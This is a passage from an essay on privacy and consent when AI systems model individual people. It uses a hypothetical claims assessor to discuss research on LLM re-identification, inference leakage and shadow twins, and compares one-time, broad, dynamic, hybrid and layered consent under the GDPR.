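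An assistant with a memory also changes what people go on to say. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin simulated 300 users, with attributes taken from American census data, who each talked to an assistant over 80 sessions. When the assistant could consult its notes from earlier sessions, the full record revealed more about the user than when it could not, and the gap generally widened over time. The assistant would mention something from an earlier session as if it were settled, the user would confirm it or let it pass, and the confirmation went into the notes. In Lena's case, the assistant might write that it has kept Thursday morning free "for your usual appointment". If she replies "thanks", the assistant records its guess as a fact.

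Language models simulated the users, so the results are limited evidence about people. In a pilot with eight human participants, however, the assistant inferred more new attributes about every participant when its memory was on.

### Putting names back

Organisations that want to share personal records often remove the names first, but this has never been very safe. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known estimate that postcode, birth date and sex are together enough to single out 87% of Americans. Most people were protected by the work involved, since matching free text to a person took a skilled investigator hours.

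Lermen and colleagues tested how much of that protection is left. They took the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, and gave the profiles to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 users, or 67%, and gave a wrong name 25 times. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. In another test, they split Reddit users' histories into two parts a year apart and had language models match the parts. The models correctly matched about a third of 5,000 users at a setting where 99% of the proposed matches were correct. People's interests and circumstances evidently stay recognisable for a year, which matters for a two-year archive like Lena's.

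They also measured the effect of aggregation. Using only users' opinions about films, they tried to match people's posts in one Reddit community with their posts in others. The system found 3.1% of the users when the two sets of posts had one film in common, and 48.1% when they had ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their Hacker News users were easier to find than most, because people who publish their own LinkedIn page may never have cared about anonymity. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) helps show how much a person's online presence matters. In 1,250 real interviews about people's use of AI at work, which Anthropic had published without names, Wen and Li verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They then wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages, and the best models named the right person 47.0% to 48.3% of the time. The 3.4% is probably too low, because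 it includes only confirmed matches. The 48% is too high for anyone with little about themselves online. The rate for an insurance assessor is likely to be closer to the lower figure.

Removing more names often doesn't prevent identification. Wen and Li masked people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that models had been able to identify, and at least one model still found the right person in 85.3% of them. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) explains that context and combinations of attributes are what identify people in interviews. Lena's notes on her reasoning contain a lot of both. If one note mentions that she used to be a roofer and another that she handled the harbour flood claims, anyone in the regional insurance trade could work out who "Assessor 14" is.

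Style and subject matter can link records even without such clues. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tried to match anonymous chatbot conversations to accounts whose earlier conversations were known. They matched at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 people who used AI for coding, and for up to about 10% of general users. At that setting, the method wrongly matched one in ten people who had no known account. That error rate makes a match poor grounds for accusing anyone. But users typically wrote only around 50 words per conversation, and Lena's software vendor would hold two years of her writing under her own name.

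### How a working system gives things away

A model in daily use can expose someone without anybody trying, whereas identifying an anonymous person takes a deliberate search. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (Salha-Galvan and Xu, 2026) describes four channels for this exposure: data-access, inferential, behavioural and compositional leakage.

Data-access leakage occurs when a system fetches or passes on more data than the task needs. An assistant might open someone's medical records to choose a restaurant, or send a home address to an outside tool that doesn't need it. Chatbot websites already pass on more than most users would guess. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded the network traffic. Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company during that single chat.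 Three sent readable parts of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records how visitors use a web page. Where a chatbot had a private mode, it substantially reduced the tracking.

Lena's fertility example is a case of inferential leakage. Salha-Galvan and Xu consider an inference a privacy matter when the system derives something sensitive that the task does not require or that the person would not reasonably expect, particularly if it keeps the result or reuses it elsewhere. They do not treat every inference as a violation, since personalisation consists largely of guessing what people want. The company's model is meant to infer that Lena distrusts estimates without photographs, but not that she is trying to have a child.

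With behavioural leakage, other people learn something from what the system does. Suppose the model also schedules site visits and keeps steering colleagues away from certain mornings. A colleague who notices the pattern learns something about Lena, even if the system never mentions her health. Hiding the list of inferences from users would not prevent this, because the inference still shapes the output.

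Compositional leakage appears only over several interactions or across several parts of a system. A manager might ask the model whether Lena would take on a travel-heavy portfolio, then whether she would want a secondment from January, then whether she would rather work part-time. No single answer would reveal much about her. Salha-Galvan and Xu conclude that auditors should examine whole histories of use, because every component and every answer could pass its own check while the system as a whole exposed someone. They offer an argument and a classification without measurements of their own, but the film experiment and the simulated 80 sessions both support their conclusion.

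### Does an inference take anything from anyone?

One could reply that nobody took anything from Lena. She agreed to the recording, her colleagues could see her calendar, and an observant person at the next desk might have guessed. People draw conclusions about each other all day, and it would be strange to call that a violation. Users of these systems often don't mind either. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories, and on average they reacted with more curiosity than distress.

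The best-known answer is the theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which the information was shared. Judging a flow means asking who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. Lena put the early appointments in her calendar so that colleagues would know when she was away. The conclusion about fertility treatment is a different kind of information, about her body, and it reaches a manager who is deciding on a posting. She might readily tell her doctor the same fact, but her consent to colleagues seeing her appointments does not extend to her manager receiving that conclusion.

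The rest of Monteiro and colleagues' study fits this theory fairly well. Most participants found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some of these inferences were wrong or distorted, and others were correct but concerned things the person wanted hidden. Participants were generally comfortable with the chatbot company using the inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the same information. However, the participants were 18 volunteers looking at their own chatbot histories. Employees who see what their manager can look up might be less curious and more alarmed.

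Contextual integrity is weak here because it relies on norms that people broadly share, and there are no settled norms for a model of a colleague. If such models become common, people may come to expect them, and information flows that now seem outrageous would then count as normal. Objecting to those flows would require a reason beyond shared norms.

Rainer Mühlhoff, another philosopher, proposes the idea of predictive privacy. On his account, someone violates a person's predictive privacy when they use many other people's data to predict sensitive information about that person, against their will or without their knowledge, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect somebody's wellbeing or freedom. This bears directly on the objection about freely shared data. The link between clustered morning appointments and fertility treatment comes from thousands of other people's records and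 writings, not from Lena's calendar. She can decide what to share about herself, but she has no say over how revealing other people's data make it. Even a very discreet person becomes easier to predict as others disclose more.

The objection is right when Mühlhoff's condition about decisions isn't met. If a system makes a guess about someone, never uses it and then deletes it, the harm is hard to name.

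In 2019 the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a right to reasonable inferences. It would cover inferences that are invasive or damaging to someone's reputation, hard to verify, and used for important decisions. The organisation would have to justify in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why it is relevant to the purpose, and whether the method is accurate and statistically reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterwards. Lena's employer could defend "distrusts estimates without photographs" on all of these grounds. It could not defend the inference about fertility treatment, even with a very accurate model, because that conclusion should have no bearing on who goes abroad. The right is a proposed reform, and how far existing law protects inferred data is a separate question.

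### Can a wrong guess breach privacy?

Suppose the system is mistaken. Lena was driving her sister to the clinic, and she knew the price of the injections because she had collected them. One might think the system has not breached Lena's privacy, since it has not discovered any secret of hers, and that she can complain only of inaccuracy, or perhaps even defamation.

That is plausible as a point about words, but in practice a wrong guess can push a person to reveal related private facts. To correct the record, Lena would have to tell her employer that she is not having treatment, and probably explain the appointments, which would expose her sister. Kaneko and colleagues found the same problem in their simulations. Users who corrected a wrong value disclosed the right one, and wrong values left uncorrected became entrenched in the record.

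Refusing to answer did not help either. In one set of runs, simulated users without health insurance declined to discuss the subject 14 percentage points more often than insured users did, so a refusal was evidence of being uninsured. After a refusal, the system's predictions shifted by 33 points towards "not covered". For disability the shift was 21 points. The system makes the same inference about people who have nothing to hide and simply dislike the question.

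*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested language models on 150 invented people and found that nearly half of what a personalised model holds about a user is something the user never communicated. Some of these additions are reasonable inferences, while others are stereotypes or inventions. In a pilot with repeated conversations, 9 of 12 models added new inferred attributes at a steady rate of roughly 5 to 15 per round.

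So the objection holds for a wrong guess that nobody keeps or acts on. Once an organisation stores the guess and consults it, the person must either live with a false account of their private life or reveal the truth to correct it. The false account of Lena also contained a fairly accurate clue about her sister, who never worked for the company.

### Is the mind a special case?

Lena's notes are also worrying because they record how she thinks. In 2017, the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed new human rights in response to technology that can read or alter brain activity. One of these, a right to mental privacy, would protect people from others obtaining information from their brains without consent. It rests on the moral claim that people need one place where they can entertain a thought, doubt it and drop it without answering to anybody.

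Brain-reading at work and school has begun in a modest way. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2023) describes a headband, tried in some Chinese schools, that measures electrical activity from the scalp and is meant to give teachers data on pupils' attention. The paper also notes wide interest in monitoring employees' brains. Critics doubt that such devices measure attention reliably. Even a reliable one might not distinguish a worker absorbed in a spreadsheet from one absorbed in a phone.

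An employer could probably learn far more about a claims assessor's mind from her daily notes than from a headband that records her brain activity. This is a problem for definitions of mental privacy that are limited to brain data. The legal scholar Nita Farahany and her colleagues have argued for a broader category called cognitive biometrics, which also covers other bodily signals, such as heart rate and eye movements, when someone uses them to infer mental states. By the same reasoning, the category could extend to keystrokes, and then to text.

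Extending the right that far would make it too broad. Almost any observation of a person supports some guess about their mental state, so a right that covered all of them would forbid noticing that a colleague looks tired. It might be better to base protection on how much control the person has over what they reveal. Lena chooses her words in a note and can leave out a doubt, but she cannot choose what her pulse reveals, and hardly anyone controls the pauses between their keystrokes. On that view, her pulse and keystroke records deserve more protection than their dullness suggests. Her notes deserve it too, because a model can find things in them that she did not know she was revealing.

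### People in someone else's records

The sister is a bystander, someone who appears in another person's records without having agreed to it. The message archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used for the Personal Imitation Game includes many bystanders. It covers the lead author's 4,637 conversations with 2,949 people on six platforms. The lead author sent only 38.9% of the messages. The other 265,000 or so came from other people, including family, colleagues, former partners and friends who have since died.

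The researchers let only the lead author see the raw messages, and he filtered out sensitive conversations. The software replaced names with codes, and a person watched every game in case the AI revealed private information. The researchers destroyed the archive at the end. A commercial service or a curious individual would have little reason to take these precautions.

People also show different sides of themselves to different audiences. An early prototype that drew only on the author's family messages was polite and reserved, while one that drew only on his Tinder messages was aggressively flirtatious. The final system pooled messages from all six platforms. A model built that way can carry a manner, a joke or something said in confidence from one relationship into another, and the other person in the original conversation can't prevent it.

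The issue reached the general public in August 2026, when OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages, as Wellyanto and colleagues recount. Much of the criticism concerned the people who exchange messages with the user. They get no notice when the user connects their shared history to ChatGPT, and they cannot opt out.

The plugin lets one party to a conversation open years of private exchanges to a company with its own rules on retention, training and legal access. Defenders can point out that people have always been free to reread their old messages, search them or show one to a friend, and a rule against that would be absurd. But showing a message to a friend adds only one reader. Judged by contextual integrity, the plugin changes both who receives the messages and on what terms, even though the user's right to read them is unchanged.

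Wellyanto and colleagues would like messaging platforms to handle consent, because a platform could notify the other person, respect a refusal for a particular conversation and withdraw access later. But a platform can't enforce anyone's refusal against the August plugin, which works from a copy of the messages on the user's own computer. Asking permission also wouldn't solve the problem of old archives, since some of the people in them are unreachable or dead.

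The bystanders in Lena's data are mostly strangers. Claimants told her about burglaries, debts and illnesses to get their claims paid, and transcripts of those calls are now part of a model of Lena. Her notes expose the claimants further, because they contain her opinion of whether each one was honest. Even if Lena agrees to have her own judgement recorded, she cannot consent for the claimants.

### Shadow twins

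Records about bystanders can also be used to model them. The longest conversation in the ten-year archive contained 10,004 messages, probably enough to build a rough imitation of the friend as well as of the author. An imitation built without the friend's knowledge would be a shadow twin. Bonagiri and colleagues consider such models plausible because the necessary data is already in institutional databases and platform logs. The builder can combine workplace monitoring, purchased data and information from other people, and fill the gaps with data on similar individuals.

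If one of Lena's colleagues refused to take part in the recording, the company would still have his side of every exchange with her, along with his decisions on claims and a good deal of data on assessors like him. Nothing technical would stop it from using that data to try to predict how he would react to a new shift pattern.

Bonagiri and colleagues say that one of the main reasons to build a shadow twin is to influence the person more effectively. The builder can try several approaches on the model, then use the successful one on the person. An employer might test for burnout or interest in a union, a seller might set a personal price, and a political campaign might look for the argument that works on a tired voter. The prediction that helps Diego's therapist avoid a shaming message could help a platform choose to send one. Bonagiri and colleagues therefore argue that better accuracy can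 make such a model more dangerous in the hands of someone with a motive to manipulate.

They argue from reasoning and hypothetical cases, and report no experiment in which a shadow twin changed anyone's mind. The evidence on prediction also gives some reason for doubt. Even twins built from hundreds of answers, with people's full cooperation, often captured only a few per cent of what distinguishes one person from another. A shadow twin built from leftover data would usually do worse, so claims that a company can find anyone's weak point deserve scepticism.

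Weak prediction is less reassuring when it is applied to large groups, though. A retailer or campaign that contacts a million people can profit from a method that works slightly better than chance, while most of the harm from its mistakes falls on others. An employer that models one reluctant assessor can't rely on large numbers in this way, and its model of him may well be wrong. But he does not know that the model exists, so he cannot point out the error. If it marks him as likely to cause trouble over the new shifts, he may only notice that nobody consults him about them.

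## Can someone consent to being modelled for years?

Unlike the colleague who refused the recording, Lena agreed to a model of herself. Before the project started, she signed a form that described the recording and the planned model. Two years later, the company still relies on that signature, although the model can now do more than anyone described to her.

Consent is valid when the person has the relevant information, understands it, is free to say no, and agrees to something specific. The GDPR similarly defines consent as "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". *Best practices for studies using digital data donation* adds that inappropriate pressure of any kind makes consent invalid.

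Nearly all the evidence on whether consent can meet these conditions for years comes from medicine, especially from biobanks, which keep people's samples and health records for decades and supply them to studies that nobody had planned when the participants joined. Biobank research rarely leads to a decision about one participant, so Lena has more at stake than most biobank participants.

### What goes wrong over the years

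In month 0 the company could tell Lena that it would take screenshots, but not that the system would one day infer that she was having fertility treatment, because nobody had thought to look for that. Her archive also becomes more revealing whenever the company upgrades the model that analyses it, even if she adds nothing.

People often misunderstand arrangements much simpler than being modelled. Sieberts, Marten and colleagues (2023), in *Young people's data governance preferences for their mental health data*, asked young people in India, South Africa and the UK how a databank of mental health records should work. Some participants believed it would contain names and addresses, even though the organisers had explained that the data would be anonymous. In *I haven't met them, I don't have any trust in them*, most of the British fertility patients had agreed that researchers could receive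 information identifying them, but many thought the data were anonymous. A simulation is harder to explain than a database. Bonagiri and colleagues point out that Diego, the patient in their invented clinic, might agree to the use of his data for his care without realising that staff would try out treatments on a model of him.

Another problem with specific consent is that it doesn't cover new purposes. If Lena's form mentions only a tool for training new assessors, the company needs a new agreement for any other use. A form that mentions "improving claims handling" covers nearly everything but tells her very little. *Research under the GDPR* explains that scientists may describe their purposes somewhat more loosely than others. Copying an assessor to handle claims is mostly ordinary business, though an insurer might be tempted to call it research to get the same leeway.

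People also change, and they forget. Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019), in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, argue that participants' values may change so much that research they once welcomed offends them, and that many will stop thinking about their involvement. A right to withdraw does little for someone who no longer remembers taking part. *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* cites evidence that the preferences people state when they join a biobank do not reliably predict their later opinions.

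Illness can temporarily impair a person's ability to decide. *AI-enabled passive digital phenotyping of experiential negative symptoms in schizophrenia-spectrum disorders* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes avolition, a symptom that makes it hard to start or keep up purposeful activity, even getting out of bed or answering a text. Someone with avolition might want the monitoring to stop but never open the settings page to turn it off. A system that records until the user objects will treat their silence as agreement, even though it is not evidence that they agree.

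### The consent misconception

Someone who joins a study may well assume that agreeing to take part also settles what happens to their data. Dove and Chen call this the consent misconception in *Should consent for data processing be privileged in health research?* (2020), and think researchers make the same mistake.

Suppose a volunteer signs up to wear a sensor for a sleep study. Her signature gives consent in the research ethics sense, which protects her dignity and her control over her body. The university also needs a legal ground for processing her data, and consent is only one of the six that the GDPR accepts. If the university relies on another, such as a task in the public interest, the volunteer believes that the processing depends on her consent when it does not.

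The difference matters if she changes her mind. If consent was the legal ground for processing her data, the university can no longer process it unless another purpose justifies keeping it. If she consented only to taking part, her withdrawal may not affect earlier research or the data behind it.

Dove and Chen think health researchers should normally ask for consent to process people's data, unless asking would be onerous or would damage the study. They criticise the GDPR because it lets researchers choose a legal ground other than consent even when asking would be easy. But they do not want the law to demand consent for all data processing in health research, and they also criticise Irish rules from 2018 that require explicit consent unless a committee decides that the public interest in the research significantly outweighs the need for it.

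Bonagiri and colleagues argue that consent to data processing is not consent to being modelled. Lena could agree to join the project and to let the company store her messages, without agreeing that a colleague may question a simulation of her while she is on holiday.

### One agreement at the start

Traditional one-time consent covers a single study with a known procedure, and any new study needs a new agreement. A researcher testing how treadmill exercise affects muscle can list the risks, such as strain or an infected biopsy wound, and the volunteer can weigh them.

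Asking people again is expensive when a biobank has thousands of participants and starts new studies every week. Mikkelsen and colleagues add that the people who fail to reply may differ from those who do, which biases the results. Neither problem applies to Lena, because the company has only one person to ask and she works in the building. Much of the literature on consent is about how to avoid asking huge numbers of people again, and an organisation that models one known person can't use numbers as an excuse.

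With broad consent, people agree once to a general programme and the rules for running it. UK Biobank works this way. Mikkelsen and colleagues defend the approach, arguing that the main danger to participants is a leak or misuse of their information. That risk depends on how the biobank guards and shares its data. Staff can explain this properly in person at the start, because they only have to do it once.

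The usual objection is that nobody can give informed consent to studies that do not exist yet. Regulators have sometimes agreed. The Swedish data protection authority suspended the LifeGene biobank in 2013, after it had recruited many participants, because its broad consent did not describe the research well enough to meet forthcoming rules (Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues, 2017, *Dynamic Consent*). Mikkelsen and colleagues concede that some participants may contribute to research they would have refused.

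### Consent that people can change

Dynamic consent is the best-known attempt to do better. In *Dynamic consent*, Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014) describe an online account where participants can see how researchers use their samples and data, change their permissions, and choose how often researchers contact them. They can ask to approve each project, or give broad consent and ignore the updates. They can take a break when a chronic illness gets worse, and a carer can manage the account for them. Software would attach participants' choices to the data in machine-readable form, so anyone who received the data would also receive the conditions on its use. Those conditions could stay attached to one of Lena's notes, but not to the note's influence on a model's weights.

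The longest trial of dynamic consent is CHRIS, a health study in a rural district of northern Italy, which has used it since 2011. Participants fill in the consent form on a screen at the study centre. They have to accept some items, such as storage of their samples, but can change their answers to others at any time, including whether the study may share their data and what should happen to it if they die or lose capacity. Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022), in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, report that 13,393 people had joined by 2018 and that 22 of them, about one in 600, had changed a choice. The median change came 18 days after signing.

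The small number of changes could mean that participants were content. In a 2014 survey they said they valued being able to change their minds, and between 77% and 86% took part in two smaller studies within the project. It could also mean that most people never thought about the form again. Changes made within weeks seem more like second thoughts about a form than shifts in values over the years. Mascalzoni and colleagues expect more changes as the study grows, and acknowledge that they did not formally assess outcomes. A film that replaced the spoken introduction cut the explanation from about 20 minutes to five, and staff believed that people understood more, but nobody seems to have tested this.

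Other evidence is mixed. *Building the foundations for global data banking in digital phenotyping* (O'Dea, Naz and colleagues, 2026) says that reviews report better engagement and retention. One of the reviews it relies on, *A rapid review of the benefits and challenges of dynamic consent* (Lay, Gasparini and colleagues, 2025), starts by noting that the value of investing in these systems is unclear. O'Dea and colleagues also describe a randomised trial with young people in which enrolment did not differ between models of consent and governance. Clear explanations did improve participation, so a study with little money might do better to hire a good writer than to pay for an elaborate consent platform.

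Critics of dynamic consent worry most about consent fatigue. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* compares it to the way people accept privacy terms on websites, clicking without reading after enough requests. Kaye and colleagues reply that this misdescribes dynamic consent, because anyone who dislikes frequent requests can give broad consent through the same platform. Mikkelsen and colleagues respond that the platform then has the weaknesses of broad consent, while asking for fresh consent for each study brings back the problem of repeated requests.

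They also object that a researcher who takes consent in person can make sure the participant has privacy and time, while someone who clicks at home may have a relative looking over their shoulder. This matters a good deal for Lena, who would be clicking at her desk on a computer that takes screenshots.

### The hybrid model

Mikkelsen and colleagues want to fix broad consent by making it "deep". For every new study, a reviewer would decide, separately from the usual ethics review, whether it falls within what participants agreed to. Participants would also keep receiving information for as long as the biobank holds their data.

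O'Dea and colleagues adapt this for a databank they are building of phone and wearable data from young people with depression. In their hybrid model, each participant gives one authorisation at the start, with separate permissions for storing data. Researchers send a summary every year. They send a notice with a chance to opt out only if the project's scope or access rules change. Changes in how researchers process the data, such as training a new AI model, go through dynamic consent, which lets participants update, pause or withdraw their permission.

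The hybrid is meant to save people's attention for the changes that matter. The proposal is recent, and its support comes from biobanks and other health studies. O'Dea and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether it is feasible to let participants share in such decisions. I expect it will be hard to separate routine processing from new processing. Laboratories adopt new models every few months, so either participants will get frequent requests or somebody at the databank will decide that the latest model is not really a change. Opt-out notices also suit people with depression poorly, because an unwell person has to object.

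Participants who withdraw can keep their data out of future training, but models already trained on it remain. That may be tolerable when each person is one among thousands. But a model of Lena is trained almost entirely on her data, so the consequences of withdrawal are larger.

### Separate permissions

Layered consent asks a person to agree separately to each thing an organisation does with them, rather than to a study as a whole. Bonagiri and colleagues list separate permissions for collecting data, modelling the person's mind, simulating them, intervening, acting in their name, sharing with third parties and secondary use (any use beyond the original purpose). Maya, the designer in their other invented case, could let her twin draft messages but not send them. Separate permissions are meant to stop an organisation from treating consent to one thing as consent to another, which Bonagiri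 and colleagues call consent laundering.

This design best fits person-specific models because it separates the steps at which the risk changes. Bonagiri and colleagues propose it but do not test it in a trial. Mikkelsen and colleagues raise a good objection to tiered consent, a similar design in which people choose among categories of research. They imagine a woman who agrees to cancer research, assuming it will never involve cloning human tissue. Cloning later becomes a standard method in the field, and the biobank uses her samples because it recorded the category she ticked but not her reason.

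Lena might tick "simulation" on a consent form because she pictures trainees practising on old claims. Her manager could later simulate how she would react to a pay cut. The same tick would cover this, though she would never have agreed to it. A line under each box where people could write why they agreed would give a reviewer something to judge new uses against.

### What happens at months 0, 8 and 24

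In month 8 Lena becomes severely depressed. She works for three more weeks before she sees a doctor, and her notes from those weeks are full of doubt about claims she would normally settle in minutes. She then takes two months off. She can follow a discussion about her data on some days but not on others. In month 24 she resigns to join a competitor, and the company wants to keep the model.

| Design | Month 0 | Month 8 | Month 24 |
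|---|---|---|---|
| One-time consent | Signs for one stated use | Nothing, unless the use changes | New agreement for any use the form did not cover |
| Broad consent | Agrees to a general programme and its rules | Nothing | Nothing, if the rules allow use after she leaves |
| Dynamic consent | Sets her preferences online and can name a helper | She or the helper can pause the recording | Can change or revoke each permission |
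| Hybrid model | Gives one authorisation with tiers, then gets yearly summaries | No routine contact, though she can pause | Can refuse new training, while the old model stays |
| Layered consent | Answers separate questions on recording, modelling, simulating, acting, sharing and reuse | Can withdraw modelling and leave the rest | Can, for example, allow training exercises and forbid letters in her name |

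All of these designs work reasonably well in month 0. They are weakest in month 8, when Lena is ill, because each one either does nothing or relies on her to act. Meanwhile, the system learns from three weeks of notes that misrepresent her. Even if she uses a pause button, a manager who sees that she has paused the recording may guess that something is wrong.

It would be better to agree at the start that recording stops whenever she is on sick leave, that a person she trusts can stop it earlier, and that she decides after her return whether the company may use its notes from the month before her leave. The company would have to make every absence look the same in the system, whether the cause is depression or a broken wrist.

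### May a present self bind a later one?

An arrangement like that lets Lena in month 0 decide for Lena in month 8. The old example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until the ship had passed the Sirens. Some people with bipolar disorder do something similar by signing a statement while they are well, asking for treatment they expect to refuse during an episode. A patient might also ask a clinic to keep monitoring their phone during mania, when a warning would be most useful but they would want to switch the monitoring off.

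The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a decision someone made while competent should still count after dementia leaves them unable to make it, because people care about the shape of their whole lives. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that the patient has interests now, which the earlier self may have failed to imagine. People with dementia do not regain their earlier competence, and the case for holding someone to a past decision is much weaker when they are competent now. By month 24 Lena is well again and knows far more about the model than she did when she signed. Under the GDPR she can withdraw consent to data processing at any time, so a promise never to withdraw it would have no force.

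The Ulysses comparison also fails because Ulysses knew what the Sirens would do to him, whereas in month 0 Lena did not know what the system would infer about her.

People seem willing to give long-lasting consent. In CHRIS, a local medical study, 86% chose to let research continue within the limits of their consent if they died or lost capacity, while 9% preferred anonymisation and 5% wanted their data and samples destroyed. But participants were giving blood and health data, and nobody was proposing to build a model that would answer questions as them.

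It also matters whether Lena commits in advance to less recording or more. If her earlier self stops the recording and her later self disagrees, she has lost a few weeks of data. If her earlier self insists on recording, the company will have read notes from the worst weeks of her life, and she can't undo that. A commitment to record less therefore needs little justification, but a commitment to record more should specify the circumstances, expire on a fixed date, and leave the decision about when it applies to someone who gains nothing from the data.

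### Can a model consent for someone who cannot?

On Lena's bad days, the company might consider asking the model whether she would want the recording to continue. Medical ethicists have debated a similar question for years. When patients cannot decide about treatment, doctors in many countries turn to a relative, who should choose as the patient would have. This is called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides it into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that following that decision is right.

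A systematic review found that relatives were wrong about what a patient would want in about a third of cases. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) adds that many relatives find the responsibility very stressful. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, most people leave no written instructions, and those that exist often fail to cover the situation that arises.

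In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes it, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds, attitudes and treatment preferences. A model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would probably want. Critics objected that a patient's own values should guide the decision, not their age, ethnicity or income. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). It would use a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own digital footprint, such as their social media posts.

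The proposal is most attractive when medicine offers no clearly better option and the choice depends on how the patient would weigh, for example, a longer life against a more independent one. A relative could use the prediction as further evidence and might feel less alone with the decision. But the title of *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) presents a dilemma, probably that the model is unnecessary if the patient wrote plainly about ventilators, because the family can read what they wrote, and unhelpful if they wrote about football and their dog, because its prediction would be a guess.

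Studies of accuracy give some reason to expect poor guesses, because language models often miss what distinguishes one person from another. Annoni and colleagues worry that patients who expect to lose capacity will trust such a system too much if its makers present it as their twin. A family might also trust it too much, and give up a correct memory of what their mother said because the model's answer is different.

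Even a very accurate predictor could only provide evidence of whether Lena would say yes. Consent is something a person does that changes what others may do to them, and Lena has not done it. Doctors can act on such evidence because they have to decide whether to treat the patient, and neither choice is neutral. A company can simply stop recording, so the argument for predicted consent is much stronger for decisions about a ventilator than for recording someone's screen.

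Using Lena's model to authorise more modelling of Lena would also be circular. The company that built the model benefits from approval, and the training data all come from a period when she was going along with the recording. Software would be better used to help her decide for herself on the days when she can, with short questions and a record of her previous answers.

### Saying no to an employer

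Lena's employer wrote her form and pays her, a problem that no redesign of the form would fix. Dove and Chen quote the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, on clinical trials. The Board holds that consent is not freely given where there is a clear imbalance of power, and its examples include people in "any situation of institutional or hierarchical dependency". An employee is about as clear a case as there is, and the Board's general guidance on consent is sceptical about employers who rely on it.

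People can feel unable to refuse even when nobody threatens them. *Participants' Comprehension of the Informed Consent in an Epidemiological Study* describes participants in dementia research who saw signing as a customary procedure with no alternative, because that was their experience of medical care. Employees sign many forms on the same assumption.

If Lena would lose a promotion, or even her manager's goodwill, by refusing, then her agreement is weak evidence that she wants the project. Saying so doesn't treat her as unable to run her own life. She is an experienced professional with her own reasons for taking part, and it would be odd to tell her that her agreement counts for nothing.

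An employer can sometimes reduce the consequences of refusing, for example by running an optional survey through an outside firm so that managers never learn who declined. This does not work for a model of one person. The company wants Lena's judgement, so if there is no model of Lena, everyone knows why. Bonagiri and colleagues call for people to be able to decline a cognitive digital twin without losing access to work, care, education or public services. For Lena, that would have to include a written promise that refusing will not affect her pay or duties, and probably an agreement negotiated by staff representatives, who can object to a clause without seeming difficult about their own case.

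Collective bargaining also has a drawback, because a majority could accept terms that Lena dislikes. She should keep an individual right to refuse, whatever the staff agree. The people in the Caixin report who had to turn their experience into prompts for their employers seem to have had neither collective bargaining nor a right to refuse.

### Should consent carry this much weight?

Some scholars think the whole approach is mistaken. In 2013 the legal scholar Daniel Solove criticised privacy self-management, the practice of giving people information and choices and leaving them to manage their own privacy. People don't read notices, and they misjudge risks when they do. Even perfectly rational people would fail to protect themselves, because too many organisations hold their data, and because harm from combining data, like the inference about Lena's fertility treatment, isn't visible in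 any single decision to share.

In 2014, Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum argued that a notice short enough to read leaves out the details that matter. They also argued, much as Mühlhoff does, that disclosures by a minority expose everyone else, so refusing may do little to protect a person.

There is little evidence that better tools can answer these objections. Hardly anyone in CHRIS changed a choice, and no tool lets Lena veto what can be inferred about her from other people's data. A better reply is that consent does more than manage risk. Dove and Chen value it as a sign of respect and as a bond in which each side tells the other about its interests and duties. A company that modelled Lena without asking would wrong her even if the model never harmed her. Solove himself saw that if the law forbids whatever people might consent to unwisely, it takes away choices that some of them would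 make for good reasons. A patient might, for example, want a clinic to watch for signs of relapse.

Barocas and Nissenbaum would also keep consent. They compare it with consent to surgery. A patient can agree to an operation without understanding much anatomy because her signature waives only a few of her protections. The surgeon still has to be competent, act in her interest and keep her secrets.

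Lena's employer has general duties under data protection and employment law, but there is no settled professional standard for what a company may ask a model of its own employee. Her consent therefore has to give her the protection that a surgeon's obligations give a patient. Rules that applied whatever she signed would make her less dependent on that consent. The company could be barred from asking the model about her health, from using notes written during an illness in a dispute with her, and from sending decisions in her name after she has left. Within those limits, it would be reasonable to let her decide whether trainees may practise on her old claims.

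## What happens when consent is withdrawn?

When Lena resigns in month 24, she also withdraws her consent and asks the company to delete everything it holds about her. Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets her withdraw at any time and requires the company to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. The company has to stop whatever relied on her consent, but her withdrawal does not make the past two years of recording unlawful. Article 17, the right to erasure, then requires the company to delete her personal data without undue delay, unless it has another legal ground for keeping the data or an exception applies.

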